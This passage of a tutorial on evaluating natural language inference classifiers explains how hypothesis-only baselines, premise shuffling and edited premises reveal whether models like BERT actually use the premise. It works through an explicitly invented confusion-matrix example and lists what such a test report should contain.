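A hypothesis-only classifier's accuracy fell from 69.0% to 15.4%, as one would expect when its answers can't change with the premise. It is now wrong for both new premises if it was right before, and right for exactly one of the two if it was wrong before, so its accuracy should be (100% − 69%) / 2 = 15.5%.

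By the same calculation, BERT would have scored (100% − 90.4%) / 2 = 4.8% if the edits had not changed its answers. It scored 54.3%, so it changed its answer for at least half of the new premises, though it still got many of them wrong.

Some edits were very subtle. One changed "in front of a grill" to "in front of a chair" to make "A man is outside" neutral. Even a BERT trained on rewritten premises scored only 66.3% on them, although it had far fewer training examples. BERT's errors may therefore come partly from difficult or debatable pairs, not only from artifacts. Srikanth and Rudinger also used a different model and a different selection of examples, so the two accuracies are not directly comparable.

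#### What edited premises add, and what they cost

An edited premise usually stays on topic, so a classifier that only checks the topic gives the same answer as before and gets the pair wrong. The edited pair has a correct label to score against, and it resembles ordinary pairs, so unfamiliar inputs aren't a problem. The test would also reveal reliance on code words, as long as the editor changed the meaning and left the code word in place.

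But an edit can change a shortcut along with the meaning. When an editor rewrites a premise so that it entails the hypothesis, the two may share more words, and a classifier that relies on word overlap would then give the right answer. Srikanth and Rudinger tested a simple word-based classifier on their edited pairs, and it got only 16% of the SNLI ones right. That classifier uses words and short phrases but doesn't match them across the two sentences, so its low score doesn't rule out overlap as a shortcut. Pairs with the same overlap but different labels, such as the laughing girl and dog example that Ignatev and colleagues used, are a better test of whether a classifier relies on overlap.

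People who rewrite a premise to fit a label may leave cues in it, as SNLI's workers did in their hypotheses. This matters little if the classifier never trained on edited premises, because it has had no chance to learn the new cues.

Kaushik and colleagues' workers took about four minutes to revise each sentence and received $0.65 per revision. Three people checked every pair, at $0.15 per check. At those rates, 300 edited premises would take 20 hours to write and cost about $330, including checks. A language model could write them faster, but someone would still have to check the labels.

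### From raw counts to a conclusion

The following result is invented. A classifier scores 88.0% on 3,000 test pairs, in which each of 1,000 premises occurs once with every label. A strong hypothesis-only classifier scores 67%. After one random shuffle that gives no hypothesis its own premise back, the counts are:

| Original label | Predicted entailment | Predicted neutral | Predicted contradiction |
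|---|---|---|---|
| entailment | 45 | 285 | 670 |
| neutral | 20 | 300 | 680 |
| contradiction | 15 | 265 | 720 |
| **Total** | 80 | 850 | 2,070 |

The classifier matches 45 + 300 + 720 = 1,065 of the old labels, or 35.5%, slightly above the 33.3% expected by chance. The margin of error is 1.7 points by the usual formula. Shuffling the premises changed the prediction for 1,885 pairs (63%), while a repeat run on the original pairs changed only six (0.2%), so the classifier uses the premise.

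The classifier labeled 69% of the shuffled pairs "contradiction" and under 3% "entailment". "Contradiction" looks like its default label, which makes sense for a classifier trained on SNLI. This default explains most of the fall in accuracy, so the fall is weak evidence of how the classifier treats real pairs.

The three rows of the table are similar, but a chi-square test gives 23.6 with four degrees of freedom (p ≈ 0.0001), so the predictions depend somewhat on the old label. The tester reads the 45 pairs in the top left cell and finds that the new premise entails the hypothesis in 30 of them, usually because the hypothesis is as general as "There are people". Comparing the two sentences correctly therefore accounts for part of the excess over chance.

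Hypothesis cues may account for the rest. With shuffled premises, accuracy is 37.0% on the 2,010 easy hypotheses and 32.4% on the 990 hard ones. This 4.6-point gap, with a margin of error of 3.6 points, suggests that the classifier follows such cues in about one in twenty unrelated pairs.

The classifier may follow hypothesis cues more often in real pairs than in shuffled ones. These cues alone can't explain an original accuracy of 88%, but they could still account for many of the correct answers. The tester therefore picks 120 easy hypotheses that the classifier labeled correctly and has someone rewrite their premises to change the label. A second person labels the new pairs without seeing the intended labels and matches them on 114. For these 114 pairs, the classifier gives the new label for 87 (76%, with a margin of 8 points), the old label for 19 (17%) and the third label for eight.

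A justified conclusion would be:

The classifier uses both sentences. Its accuracy fell from 88.0% to 35.5% when we replaced the premises with unrelated ones, mostly because it labels unrelated pairs "contradiction". The drop therefore does not show that it compares the sentences in real pairs. When we edited premises to change the correct label, it gave the new label in 76% of 114 pairs and kept the old one in 17%. So it usually responds to relevant changes in the premise, even when the hypothesis contains cues. We did not test whether it relies on word overlap.

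#### What to report

Hessel and Lee recommend reporting a constant baseline, strong classifiers for each input alone, and the additive approximation of the best model. For premise shuffling, a report should contain:

- original accuracy, shuffled accuracy and the chance level calculated from the shuffled predictions, with margins of error
- the number of examples and shuffles, how the tester chose the new premises, and how the program kept hypotheses away from their own
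- the confusion matrix for the shuffled pairs
- the flip rate, and the flip rate of a repeat run if outputs can vary
- the premise-label score and the score of a strong hypothesis-only classifier
- shuffled accuracy on easy and hard hypotheses separately
- for edited premises, how many there were, how the tester selected them, who checked the labels, and accuracy for each label change
- the explanations that the tests leave open
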